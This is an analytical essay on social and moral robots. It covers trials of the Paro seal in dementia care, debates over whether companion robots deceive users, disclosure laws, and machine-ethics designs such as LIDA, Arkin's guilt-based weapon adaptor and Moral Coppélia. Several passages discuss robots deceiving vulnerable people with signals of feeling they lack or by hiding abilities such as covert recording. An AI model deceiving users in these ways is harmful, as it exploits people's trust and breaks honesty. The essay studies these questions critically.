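Paro has soft white fur and large black eyes, and weighs 2.7 kg, about as much as a newborn baby. According to Valentí Soler, Agüera-Ortiz and colleagues (2015), it has sensors for posture, touch, sound and light. It can blink, squeal and move its neck, flippers and tail, but it can't crawl. The systematic review *Increasing efficiency and well-being?* adds that Paro has a basic model of emotions, which lets it display states such as happiness, anger or sleepiness, and that it can learn to respond to a name.

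These emotions, like Kismet's, concern only the robot itself. Nothing in the descriptions suggests that Paro registers whether the person holding it is sad. Paro is an empathy-eliciting agent. Care staff hope that looking after the seal will calm or cheer the person, as visits from real animals can. A robot also suits homes where live animals would be a health risk or frighten some residents.

### A trial with a switched-off seal

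The best evidence on Paro comes from Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*. They randomly assigned 28 Australian care homes, with 415 residents who had dementia, to three groups. Residents in nine homes received Paro for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. Residents in ten homes had the same sessions with Paro's robotic features disabled, which made it a plush toy. The other nine homes continued their usual care.

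An assistant handed over the seal with a short scripted introduction, left, and came back 15 minutes later. In earlier studies someone had stayed to lead the session, so it was hard to tell whether the seal or that person's company had helped.

To measure the seal's immediate effect, the assistants filmed residents for 15 minutes before a session and 15 minutes during it. Trained coders then timed how long each person showed pleasure, anger, agitation and other states. Care staff also filled in a questionnaire about each resident's agitation over the previous two weeks.

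The table shows the main results as effect sizes, meaning the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation. Moyle and colleagues count 0.2 as small and 0.6 as medium.

| Outcome | Paro compared with switched-off seal | Paro compared with usual care | Switched-off seal compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 more | – | – |
| Talking to the seal | 0.29 more | – | – |
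| Pleasure | no significant difference | 0.20 more | no significant difference |
| Neutral expression | no significant difference | 0.18 less | 0.20 less |
| Agitation on video | no significant difference | 0.12 less | no significant difference |
| Agitation in staff questionnaire | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The working Paro seal held people's attention better than the toy did, but the trial did not show that it improved their mood or agitation more. Paro did better than usual care on pleasure, and the toy did not. In the direct comparison, Paro's advantage over the toy was 0.79 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 points in the toy's favour to 1.74 in Paro's, so the robotics may provide a modest benefit or none.

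Some of Paro's appeal was novelty. In the first week, pleasure scores were 6.15 points higher during sessions with Paro than before them, and 0.65 points higher with the toy. In the tenth week, the increases were 2.71 and 1.52. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the researchers found little sign of a lasting effect.

In weeks one and five, residents with Paro also showed more anger than those in usual care. The videos showed that this came from a small number of people, who were angry because the seal had interrupted them, other residents kept handling it, or the assistant took it away. The staff questionnaire is weak evidence either way, since many staff left it unfinished or blank.

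Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy may be an adequate alternative to Paro when money is short, and that care homes should not use Paro to replace staff time.

### Other trials of Paro

Shibata himself co-wrote a smaller study with Takayanagi and Kirita, *Comparison of Verbal and Emotional Responses of Elderly People with Mild/Moderate Dementia* (2014). The review *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* reports that its 30 participants talked more to Paro than to a stuffed lion. This fits the Australian result on attention.

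Reviews of the whole literature are more favourable. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?* lists seven studies in which Paro had significant effects on well-being. Three of them reported stable or better quality of life, which seemed to develop over seven to ten weeks, whereas pleasure in the Australian trial faded over the same period. The difference may come from who ran the sessions. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a study in which trained nurses led group activities with Paro. Residents with severe dementia kept a stable quality of life and used less psychotropic medication, but a nurse-led group might have helped them even without the robot.

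Counting positive studies also gives a small trial as much weight as a large one. The meta-analysis *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* includes a trial with nine people in each group and one from New Zealand in which 17 people had Paro and 17 had crafts, films or bingo. In the New Zealand trial, Paro had no main effect on quality of life, though depression and loneliness fell slightly.

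In a newer trial, *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, six group homes used Paro either once or three times a week for a month, again without health professionals leading the sessions. Among the 85 participants, the burden on caregivers fell significantly in the homes with three sessions a week, but the improvement in residents' symptoms was not significant (p = 0.068). Every home used a working robot seal, so the trial compared how often Paro was used and did not test whether a toy would have worked as well.

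### The Sparrows' argument

Robert Sparrow first made the case against robot companions when Sony was selling AIBO, a plastic robot dog, with publicity that called it "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, accepts that people may come to love the machine and even relax when they stroke it. But a real dog is a companion because it has experiences to share, and its needs give its owner the chance to be kind. AIBO had neither experiences nor needs. He argues that an owner would have to mistake it for a real animal, at some level, to benefit much from it.

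Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, extend the argument to robots as carers and companions for older people. It has four steps:

1. Robots do not care about anyone, and will not in the foreseeable future.
2. People who benefit from feeling cared for by a robot therefore do so because they are deluded about it.
3. The delusion is bad for them, even if it makes them happy.
4. It is therefore wrong to place robots in roles where they succeed only by deluding people.

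The claim that robots don't care is hardly in dispute for Paro. The Sparrows defend it for more advanced robots too, because some caring responses, such as crying with a friend, make sense only between beings who share the same frailties. They add that if robots did come to have real feelings, replacing human relationships with robot ones would presumably not be wrong. (Some researchers have since proposed building robots that feel.)

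The delusion could be an unconscious reaction to how the robot behaves rather than a conscious belief. The Sparrows admit in a footnote that people who know exactly what a robot is might still enjoy it. They compare this to having an interesting view from the window, which is pleasant but a poor substitute for human contact.

The Sparrows give two reasons why the delusion is bad. The first is that people have a duty to see the world as it is, though the Sparrows call breaking it only a minor moral failure. The more important reason is that people want to *be* loved, not just to believe that they are. The Sparrows borrow a thought experiment from Robert Nozick, in which a machine gives someone a convincing illusion of a much better life. Most people would refuse to give up their real life for it, which suggests that a pleasant illusion doesn't give them what they want. On this view, a lonely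 woman who thinks her robot loves her is happier but not better off.

### What users believe about their robots

The most direct reply is that users aren't deluded. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper argued in 2017 that deception requires creating a false belief on purpose, and that Paro can comfort people without anyone intending them to take it for a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey answer in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2021) that deception needs no intention, since a moth's camouflage deceives birds without the moth planning it. If Paro's behaviour leads someone to think it has feelings, that person is deceived, whatever its makers wanted.

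The two sides are partly discussing different beliefs. A man may know that Paro is not a real seal and still think it is fond of him. Only the second belief matters to the Sparrows' argument, and it is harder to study.

Many owners of robot pets seem neither fully deceived about them nor inclined to treat them as mere machines. In 2003 Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Jennifer Hagman published an analysis of 6,438 messages from online forums about the robot dog AIBO. Writers often described the dog as if it had intentions or was good company, but seldom as if it had moral standing, such as a right to respect. The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* describes an owner who felt too guilty to sell her robot dog when a buyer arrived with $850. She said she knew intellectually that her dogs had no feelings, but was protective of them.

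The Sparrows could say that such an owner is unconsciously deluded. But this would make their claim almost impossible to test, because any warm reaction to a robot would count as evidence of delusion. People also cry at films without believing the characters exist. In *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, Rodogno uses philosophers' work on such reactions to argue that affection for a robot pet need not be sentimental. Mark Coeckelbergh gave a similar reply in 2010. According to a lecture page from Lancaster University, he compares bonds with robots to children's bonds with teddy bears and adults' bonds with pets or favourite gadgets. He later compared robots to magic shows, in which the audience helps create the illusion and may know it is a trick.

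The defence that users are only pretending works only for people who can stop pretending. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that those who understand robots least, including young children and people with cognitive impairments, are the least likely to recognise the deception. They cite the use of ordinary baby dolls in dementia care, where many people come to believe that their doll is a real baby, and some try to feed it or give up their own bed for it. If a plastic doll can have this effect, a robotic seal that moves and squeals surely can.

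The doll also shows that the false belief doesn't depend on robotics. The Sparrows' objection should therefore apply to dolls and plush toys that someone mistakes for living things, although nobody programmed those to look affectionate.

The Paro trials offer indirect evidence on whether comfort depends on delusion. If it came mainly from the illusion that Paro responds with affection, switching the seal off should have removed most of it, but the researchers found no significant difference in mood over the ten weeks. Residents might also have mistaken the switched-off seal for an animal, however. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* also reports that people with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more from Paro. If delusion produced the benefit, the most impaired residents might have been expected to gain most, because they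 are easiest to delude. But severe dementia may limit how people respond to anything, and the researchers did not ask residents in either trial what they thought the seal was.

In *Alone Together* (2011), the psychologist Sherry Turkle raised an objection that doesn't depend on a false belief. She had watched nursing home residents with Paro. One resident, a 72-year-old woman whose son had broken off contact with her, decided that the seal was sad too, and by comforting it she comforted herself. Turkle found this troubling because nobody was there to understand the woman's loss. She feared that people would come to accept such company as enough, and later described it as "the illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship". People could lower their expectations in this way even if they fully understood what the robot was. It would take years of observation to find out whether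 they do.

### Appearances in human care

Another reply is that the robot only appears to care, but this does not make it worse than a human. Coeckelbergh argues that people have no direct access to each other's feelings and judge a friend's concern by words, expressions and behaviour, so it seems unfair to demand more of a robot.

A tired nurse or care worker may speak warmly to a patient without feeling any warmth, and it would be strange to say that this harms the patient. If the feeling behind the words were all that mattered, much professional kindness would fail the Sparrows' standard.

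The nurse and Paro still differ in what they would do next. If the patient has chest pain, the nurse will fetch a doctor, whether or not she feels warm towards him, while Paro will go on moving its flippers. The patient's welfare affects how the nurse ranks her actions, which is motivation in the sense used for virtual agents. An appearance of care is good enough only if the behaviour behind it is reliable, because someone who believes that a robot "cares" may be relying on it to notice trouble and act. That belief can be false for reasons that have nothing to do with whether the robot has feelings.

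In 2020, John Danaher distinguished three kinds of robot deception. A robot can give false information about the outside world, for example by telling a resident that her daughter has phoned when she hasn't. It can signal a feeling or ability it lacks, as Paro does when it seems contented. Or it can hide an ability it has, for example by turning its head away while its cameras continue to record.

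Danaher thinks that false signals of feeling may not be deception, because consistent behaviour is the only evidence anyone has of another's inner life. He is much more worried about a robot's hidden abilities, which he regards as a betrayal. Sharkey and Sharkey share this concern. An older person who takes a robot for a friend might confide in it without realising that the company behind it can pass the information on or use it to sell them things.

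I doubt that false signals of feeling are as innocent as Danaher suggests, because they can persuade people to confide in a robot. Paro can't exploit what people tell it, but a talking companion with an internet connection could.

### Weighing deception against welfare

Dementia care already involves benevolent lies. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) gives the example of a woman with dementia who asks where her dead parent is, and whose carer answers that the parent will come tomorrow. The truth might make her grieve as if for the first time, and she might soon ask again. Carers also tell "therapeutic lies" to get people to take medicine, to avoid aggression or to save time on explanations. Saving time mostly helps the carer, so a well-meant lie may not be for the person's benefit.

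Sharkey and Sharkey want to judge robots by their likely effects on individuals and society, whatever their makers intend. They accept that some deceptions are harmless fun and that Paro may do good, but they list more possible harms. People might neglect other relationships in favour of the robot or become anxious about its welfare, and families might visit less because they think the robot meets an older person's need for company. Institutions might also overestimate what a robot understands and give it decisions it can't make. In a 2012 article, the Sharkeys had already treated deception as one concern among several, along with loss of human contact, privacy and personal liberty.

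This approach weighs benefits against harms instead of prohibiting deception, so it requires measurements. In the Australian trial, Paro's advantages over usual care were small and faded after the sessions. Benefits of that size could justify slight confusion about a toy seal, but not the loss of a daily conversation.

The Sparrows think such a loss of human contact is likely. In Australian high-care homes, staff accounted for 75 to 80% of operating costs, so a manager with a robot would be tempted to employ fewer people. For many frail people, they add, the only regular human contact is with those who wash them, feed them or clean their rooms. A cleaning robot that deceives nobody could therefore do more damage than Paro. This second argument would stand even if every reply to the deception objection succeeded, though it depends on how homes are funded and run.

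The Sparrows propose that a representative group of older people spend time with experts, including critics of care robots, and then vote. The group should choose between robots and realistic alternatives, such as fewer hours of human care, rather than between robots and no care. The Sparrows predict that such a group would reject most of the proposed uses, which is a guess that could be tested.

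### What disclosure rules require in 2026

If the problem is a false belief, an obvious remedy is to tell people the truth. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder, adopted a non-binding principle that robots should not be designed to exploit vulnerable users through deception and that it should be clear that they are machines.

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has legally required providers to inform people that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Organisations that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it, except in some police uses. The Act also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability to distort someone's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

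Two American states have rules for companion software. New York requires operators to tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours after that, that they are not communicating with a human. California requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the program for a human, and regular reminders for users the operator knows are minors.

These rules mainly correct the belief that a machine is a person, and hardly anyone believes that about a robot seal. They do not require a companion to state that it has no feelings. Matthias Scheutz proposed in 2011 that the law should make robots remind users continually that they are machines without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that this would stop people from becoming attached, and worry that it could spoil the comfort some people get from a robot pet. A resident with severe dementia may also forget the reminder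 within minutes.

Disclosure could still help the relatives who decide on such a resident's behalf. In the Australian trial, next of kin gave written consent for residents who couldn't, and each resident was asked for spoken agreement before every session. A family that knows Paro doesn't recognise distress or call for help is less likely to treat it as a substitute for a visit.

Sharkey and Sharkey would require makers of robots for children or vulnerable older people to show, as drug companies must, that their products benefit users and cause no psychological harm before anyone could use them in care. For a robot like Paro, this would mean more trials that include a switched-off version and record users' distress when the seal is taken away as carefully as their pleasure when it arrives.

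## Emotions in architectures for moral machines, 2006 to 2016

Unlike a robot seal, which may mislead its owner but is unlikely to injure anyone, robots that hand out medicine or carry weapons can do serious harm. In the 2000s a small group of philosophers and engineers began to ask how such machines could take moral considerations into account, a field they called machine ethics or machine morality. Some of them thought this would require something like emotions, and between 2009 and 2012 three groups designed systems based on that idea.

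### Moor's grades of ethical agent

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four grades:

| Grade | What qualifies a machine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Using it has good or bad effects on people | a robot jockey that replaces the boys who used to ride racing camels |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built it to behave well, but it has no representation of ethics | a cash machine that pays out the right amount |
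| Explicit ethical agent | It represents ethical principles and uses them to work out what to do | a program that weighs conflicting duties to a patient |
| Full ethical agent | It makes and justifies ethical judgements, and has consciousness, intentions and free will | an adult human |

On this scale, the virtual discharge nurse is an implicit ethical agent, because it treats patients considerately only as its scriptwriters designed it to. Moor thought that machine ethics should aim for explicit agents, since nobody could settle whether a machine can be a full ethical agent. His definition of an explicit agent doesn't mention emotion, so a program that only calculates would qualify. Others doubted that such a program could choose well outside a narrow task.

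### Why rules might not be enough

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen made the best-known case for this doubt in their book *Moral Machines* (2009). They distinguished two ways of building a moral machine. In the top-down approach, the programmer writes code that applies a theory, such as the Ten Commandments or utilitarianism. In the bottom-up approach, the machine acquires good behaviour through learning or simulated evolution.

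Suppose a care robot has the rule "do not harm patients". To apply it, the robot has to know that a joke can hurt, that a patient who claims to be fine may not be, and that a chair left in the wrong place can cause a fall at night. It also has to judge when it knows enough to stop looking for dangers, a version of the frame problem in AI. Rules can also conflict. Learning avoids some of these difficulties, but the methods of the time were too weak to produce a moral agent. Wallach and Allen therefore wanted a hybrid, in which general principles check what the machine has learned.

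They added that even a machine that follows rules may need "supra-rational" faculties, including emotional intelligence and an understanding of other minds. Allen, Wallach and Iva Smit had given one reason in 2006. Newer research suggested that rational behaviour depends on emotions, which the Stoics had regarded as irrelevant and dangerous to ethical decisions. Picard had used the same argument for affective computing, and Arkin quotes the 2006 passage in *Moral Emotions for Robots*.

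This argument could support requiring a care robot to have information about other people's feelings, or to have feelings of its own. The robot clearly needs the information, because it can't avoid causing distress that it can't detect. It is much less clear that it needs feelings, but Wallach and Allen's next project gave it some.

### Moral decisions in LIDA

In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (2010), Wallach, Franklin and Allen described how a machine could make moral decisions with the same mechanisms it uses for its other decisions. They used LIDA, a general model of human thinking developed by Franklin's group in Memphis. LIDA follows the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which many unconscious processes compete for attention and the winner's content becomes available to all the others.

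A LIDA agent repeats the same cycle several times a second:

1. It recognises objects, situations and feelings in what its sensors report.
2. It combines these with memories into a model of its current situation.
3. Parts of this model compete for attention, and the program broadcasts the winning part to all its components.
4. The broadcast activates possible actions stored in memory, and the program selects one.

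In LIDA, each feeling is a node in the agent's memory with a positive or negative value. A strong feeling helps draw the agent's attention to the part of the situation it belongs to, and it makes actions linked to the feeling more or less likely. Feelings are the agent's only source of motivation, so all its choices would depend on them.

Most choices take a single cycle, but an unfamiliar one can start a longer deliberation. Wallach and colleagues use the example of an employee who is tempted to copy Photoshop, which is expensive, from work onto a home computer. One small program proposes copying it, which starts a timer. The idea of copying retrieves the rule against stealing from the agent's memory, and a second program uses the rule to raise an objection, which stops and resets the timer. A third might add that most of the use would be for work, which starts the timer again. If the timer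 runs out with no objection to the proposal, the agent acts on it.

Each restart gives the agent a little less time, so that it doesn't deliberate forever. Proposals and objections also weaken each time they win attention. If the agent applies the rule often, the rule can become a habit, linked to negative feelings, that stops the proposal from arising at all.

In this design, the rule against stealing prevents a theft only if it is strong enough to keep returning as an objection. Wallach and colleagues accept that strong proposals will in time prevail over weak objections, and that a deadline can force a decision before the agent has answered every objection. A LIDA agent short of time might therefore steal when one with more time would not. People do this too, so the design may be a good model of human decisions, but this is a questionable feature in a machine meant to behave well.

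Wallach and colleagues call LIDA morally neutral and warn that an agent built on it might act on strong impulses without considering others' needs. Feelings would motivate such an agent, but there was no way for another person's distress to become one of those feelings. The researchers wanted LIDA to respond to the faces and voices of the people its actions affect, but nobody had yet designed the components for this. LIDA also had no model of what other people believe or intend.

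Little of this existed as software. An earlier program, IDA, found new postings for US sailors at the end of a tour of duty. Parts of LIDA also ran, but others were only designs, and the account of moral deliberation existed only on paper. Wallach and colleagues do not report running the Photoshop dialogue or doing any tests, and they say that nobody could judge LIDA's moral abilities without building it. Even so, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worried about the safety of future AI, introduced the paper as perhaps the first detailed plan for programming a general moral agent.

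### Arkin's ethical adaptor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed his architecture for armed robots, with funding from the US Army. He believed such robots could eventually fight more humanely than soldiers do under stress. His final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), describes the aim as an artificial "conscience" that limits what a robot may do.

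One component, the ethical governor, checks every attack before the robot carries it out. In one simulated mission, a drone finds enemy soldiers in an area where it is allowed to attack, but they are at a funeral. The cemetery counts as a protected cultural site, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason to the human commander.

The ethical adaptor, which Arkin and Ulam (2009) presented in *An ethical adaptor*, deals with harm that the governor fails to prevent. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, explain how it works. After each strike, the robot compares the actual damage *d* with the damage *d̂* it had estimated beforehand. It does this separately for civilian casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian buildings. If *d* − *d̂* exceeds a set tolerance for any of these, the program computes an amount of guilt:

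guilt = *a* × (β − θ), where β = σ₁*n*₁ + σ₂*n*₂ + σ₃*n*₃ + σ₄*n*₄ + τ.

The four *n* values measure friendly casualties, civilian casualties, civilian casualties beyond what the target's military importance allows, and damage to buildings beyond that limit. Each σ is the weight of the corresponding harm. The threshold θ is set for each robot before the mission, τ is an adjustment from the operator, and *a* is a factor between 0 and 1 that falls as the mission becomes more important.

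The program adds the result to a running total *G*, which can only rise during a mission. Criticism from human operators can also raise it. Each class of weapon has its own limit, and more destructive weapons have lower limits. When *G* passes a limit, the robot loses that class of weapon for the rest of the mission. The final rule is

if *G* > *G*max, then *P*lethal = ∅.

Here *P*lethal is the set of lethal actions the robot may take, and ∅ is the empty set. The robot can still do reconnaissance, but it can't fire until humans have reviewed the mission or an operator overrides the block and accepts responsibility.

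In the published example, an unmanned helicopter bombs an enemy unit. It had predicted no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings, but two civilians die and a nearby building is badly damaged. The weights are infinity for a friendly casualty, 1 for a civilian casualty, 50 for each unit of excess civilian casualties and 25 for each unit of excess damage to buildings. With *a* = 0.75 and one unit of each kind of excess, the calculation is

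0.75 × (0 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.

The total passes the limit for the bombs, so the helicopter uses missiles against its next target. More civilians die than it had estimated, the total reaches the maximum of 100, and the program switches off every weapon.

The mission's importance makes a large difference. This table applies the three published values of *a* to strikes that each cause the same damage as the first one:

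| Importance of the mission | *a* | Guilt from one such strike | Strikes needed to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 77 | 2 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 57.75 | 2 |
| High | 0.5 | 38.5 | 3 |

Arkin and colleagues stress that they chose all these numbers arbitrarily, but the structure of the rule matters whatever the numbers are. The two deaths themselves contribute only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and the rest comes from exceeding the permitted damage. If the robot had correctly predicted both the deaths and the damage to the building, the comparison would not have triggered any guilt. The variable mainly records errors in the robot's estimates and almost nothing about how much suffering the robot caused.

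The formula, *a* × (β − θ), comes from a psychological model by Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck, who used it to calculate how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation. Arkin and Ulam used it to calculate how much guilt the robot should have. Arkin and colleagues say that the robot feels nothing and that "guilt" is only the name of a variable.

The adaptor ran as a prototype in MissionLab, a robot simulator, and never controlled a real weapon. The scenarios show that the program works as its designers intended, but not that it would save lives, because the researchers didn't compare civilian casualties with and without the adaptor. The adaptor also depends on information about the damage. In the example, ground forces discover the two deaths and report them. The design included a review after each mission, which might have added new prohibitions to the governor's rules, but Arkin's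 group had not built it.

In the Army project's online survey, 59% of respondents, mostly young, well-educated men with a positive attitude to technology, thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The adaptor partly allows this, since an order to fire has no effect once *G* exceeds the maximum, unless an operator explicitly overrides the restriction.

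### Whether simulated guilt is motivation or a threshold

The adaptor's guilt changes what the robot does, unlike the sympathetic face of an agent such as EMMA, so it is more than output selection. To count as motivation, the welfare of the robot's victims would have to affect how it ranks its actions. Let T(*a*) again be the value of an action for the robot's task, and let A(*G*) be the set of actions still permitted at guilt level *G*. Under the adaptor, the robot

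picks the action *a* in A(*G*) with the highest T(*a*).

Guilt acts as a threshold in the adaptor, removing some actions without changing the value of those that remain. A helicopter with 95 points of guilt behaves exactly like one with 60 if the same weapons are available. It doesn't aim more carefully to avoid further guilt, because the program computes guilt only after a strike. A person who expects to feel guilty may hold back beforehand, and one who does feel guilty often tries to make amends. Smits and De Boeck's model includes this urge to repair the harm, but the adaptor does not.

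Arkin defines emotions as a subset of motivations that modify existing behaviour instead of creating new goals, and simulated guilt fits this definition. The closest thing in his architecture to motivation in the stricter sense is in the governor, which has no emotions. Once the rules permit and require an attack, the governor searches for the weapon and aim most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians, so the welfare of strangers influences only how it attacks.

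A threshold may be the better design for a weapon. If civilian welfare were just one term in a sum, a valuable enough target could outweigh any number of deaths. A threshold can't be outweighed in this way, although the factor *a* still allows some trade-off. But the threshold works only after people have died. Alan Winfield's robots, from 2014, instead predicted the results of each possible action before acting.

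Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that a battlefield robot without compassion may seem seriously deficient. They reply that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war shows compassion, because those laws already protect civilians and the wounded. But the laws also allow some civilian deaths when the military advantage is large enough, and a compassionate soldier might hold fire when the law would let him shoot.

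### Moral Coppélia

Matthijs Pontier and Johan Hoorn, at VU University Amsterdam, worked on machines for health care. In *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* (Pontier and Hoorn, 2012), they presented a program that scores each possible action by how well it serves several moral duties, such as respecting a patient's autonomy and avoiding harm. Each duty has a weight, and the program recommends the action with the highest total. In a typical problem from this literature, a patient refuses treatment because he wrongly believes he no longer has cancer, and the carer can accept his decision or try again to persuade him. Pontier and Hoorn report that the program's decisions matched those of expert ethicists in health care.

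This first program had no emotions. Hoorn's group also had an emotion model, Silicon Coppélia, which Hoorn, Baier and colleagues describe in *Silicon Coppélia and the Formalization of the Affective Process*. The model appraises the features of the person it meets and compares them with its own goals and concerns. It then calculates its engagement with that person and its willingness to work with them, and uses these to select an action. *Moral Coppélia* (Pontier, Widdershoven and Hoorn, 2012) combined the two programs.

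They tested the combination on two thought experiments. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people would divert the trolley but would not push the man, although both actions sacrifice one life to save five. The combined system could reproduce this difference, but the moral reasoner alone could not.

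A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the system scores an action as the average of its moral and emotional values, and that doing nothing scores 0. Diverting the trolley and pushing the man save the same number of lives, so both have a moral value of 0.5. Diverting has an emotional value of −0.1 and pushing has −0.9. Diverting then scores 0.2, which is better than doing nothing, while pushing scores −0.2, which is worse.

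The researchers implemented all of this in software, but the tests were simulations of cases whose usual human answers they already knew. No patient or carer interacted with the system in these tests. The trolley result shows that emotion made the program's choices more human, but not necessarily better. Some philosophers regard the reluctance to push as moral insight, and others as a bias that a careful reasoner should overcome. If it is a bias, adding emotion made the system worse by the standard in the title of Pontier and Hoorn's paper.

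Emotion affects how Moral Coppélia ranks actions, so the system passes the part of the test for motivation that the adaptor fails. But the emotions are the agent's own reactions to people and actions, and a feeling of distance from someone could count against helping them. Other people's interests enter mainly through the moral reasoner. A later version by Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, also called *Moral Coppélia*, added personality traits and a richer account of autonomy, which covers making a meaningful choice as well as deciding for oneself.

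### The dispute over whether moral machines need emotion

In "Moral appearances" (2010), Mark Coeckelbergh argued that if morality depends on emotions, robots can't be moral, because they lack consciousness and feelings. At most they could follow rules, like psychopaths, who may know the rules but don't care about anyone. He proposed building robots that learn to create the appearance of emotions and of being fully moral. He defended this by arguing, as he also did for companion robots, that people judge one another by appearances too.

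The comparison with psychopaths is only partly convincing. Psychopaths are dangerous because they combine indifference to others with strong desires, such as for money or power. A robot that only follows rules has no such desires, but it is dangerous in situations its rules don't cover. A convincing appearance of emotion would increase the danger, since people would trust the robot in those situations. Coeckelbergh's proposal is much more about how a robot can fit into human moral life than about whether its decisions are good.

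Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who built some of the first programs for medical ethics, took the opposing view in 2007, arguing that people often fail to do what is right because emotion carries them away, and that a machine can take others' feelings into account without having any. The psychologist Paul Bloom later made a related case about people in *Against Empathy* (2016), arguing that empathy is a poor guide to who needs help because it is biased.

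Designers of emotional machines acknowledged that emotions can distort moral judgment. Wallach and colleagues warn that an agent built on the LIDA architecture may automatically develop negative feelings toward anyone outside its own group, leading to prejudice, and would need rules to correct them. Arkin thought robots could outperform soldiers partly because they would not be subject to fear or anger, and he wanted to add only selected emotions, beginning with guilt. Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner later set out, in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (2019), to use moral emotions when ethical theories recommend different actions.

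Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as an emotion. If an emotion is any internal quantity that gives other people's welfare weight in a decision, then the Andersons' duties serve the same function. If it must have everything human emotions have, including fast reactions, a link to memory and a personal stake, then LIDA's designers made a testable claim. Researchers could run the same agent on the same moral problems with its feelings, without them, and with plain numerical weights in their place. None of the three groups reported such a comparison.

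In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) objected that most earlier projects, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, tried to constrain robots with rules from outside. They proposed that a robot's morality would grow out of values that come from its own body, such as its physical needs, and would develop through its interactions with others. But valuing its own battery doesn't by itself make a robot value anyone else's comfort, so the proposal depends on how the robot gets from one to the other.

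Gordon Briggs pointed out in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* that even a perfect ethical reasoner will act wrongly if the robot misperceives the situation or misunderstands the people in it. This problem affects both sides, and emotions don't solve it unless they improve what the robot notices. Arkin's helicopter could acquire guilt for the two dead civilians only because someone on the ground had found them.

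## Empathic robots with children over weeks and months, from 2009

The Lisbon group behind FearNot! put an autonomous empathic robot into a school, where the same children played with it week after week. At the time, designers of moral machines were working with simulations and paper designs.

### The novelty effect

Children tend to be fascinated by a robot at first and lose interest later, which researchers call the novelty effect. In a field trial that Takayuki Kanda and colleagues published in 2004, a robot called Robovie spent 18 days in a Japanese elementary school to teach English. Most children lost interest after the first week. Those who kept interacting with it improved their English, but they may have been more eager to learn. The researchers then gave Robovie abilities that seemed to develop over time and had it tell children things about itself. Children were still engaged with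 this version after the second week, though slightly less than before.

A questionnaire after a single session can't show whether a robot is a good companion or just new to the user. *Long-term interactions with social robots*, by Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues, reviewed 120 long-term studies from 2003 to 2023. Its definition of long-term is lenient, requiring more than three sessions with the same users across three consecutive days.

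*Long term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* reports that users' opinions of a robot fell at first and rose again after longer use. The researchers attribute the recovery to the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what is familiar. A study lasting a few weeks could end before opinions recover.

### How iCat responded to a child

iCat was a tabletop robot cat from Philips with a movable face and no arms. It played chess on an electronic board and asked the child to move its pieces for it. The program did everything else itself, except that someone had to type in the child's name at the start.

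After each of the child's moves, a classifier used visual cues from the child and the state of the game to estimate how likely it was that the child felt good or bad. iCat then appraised the move from the child's point of view and showed one of nine facial expressions. An anticipation-based model chose the expression by comparing the outcome with what the program expected. iCat also had a mood, which was weaker than these reactions but stayed on its face for longer.

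If the child's estimated feeling was negative, iCat also offered support. The designers used four kinds from research on how people support each other:

| Kind of support | What it means | Example from iCat |
|---|---|---|
| Information | advice or guidance | comments on how to play |
| Tangible assistance | concrete help | playing a bad move on purpose |
| Esteem | strengthening the child's sense of competence | praise |
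| Emotional | expressing care or attachment | sentences of sympathy |

The iCat robot adapted its choice of responses to each child, based on earlier interactions. If a child had cheered up after praise but not after a joke, for example, a system like this would praise more and joke less. iCat also remembered who had won earlier games. It might greet a returning child by name, mention that six days had passed and add, "I won our last game, have you been practising?"

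iCat's deliberate bad move goes beyond output selection, because iCat gives up some of its chances of winning when the child is unhappy. Unlike MAX's help with the tower, the bad move has a lower task value T(*a*) than the alternative, so the child's feeling must account for the choice. This influence is still narrow, because a negative estimate of the child's feeling triggers a search for some kind of support, and nothing suggests that the child's mood affected iCat's choice of moves at other times.

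### Five weeks of chess

The group's first long-term study, published in 2009, used an iCat without this model. The robot's face showed emotions about its own performance in the game, like the blackjack character that reacted only to its own hands. The children played five times and rated the robot's social presence, the sense that someone is there. Ratings were high at first, but three aspects then declined: how much attention the children paid to iCat, how strongly they felt that their feelings and the robot's affected each other, and how strongly they felt the same about their actions.

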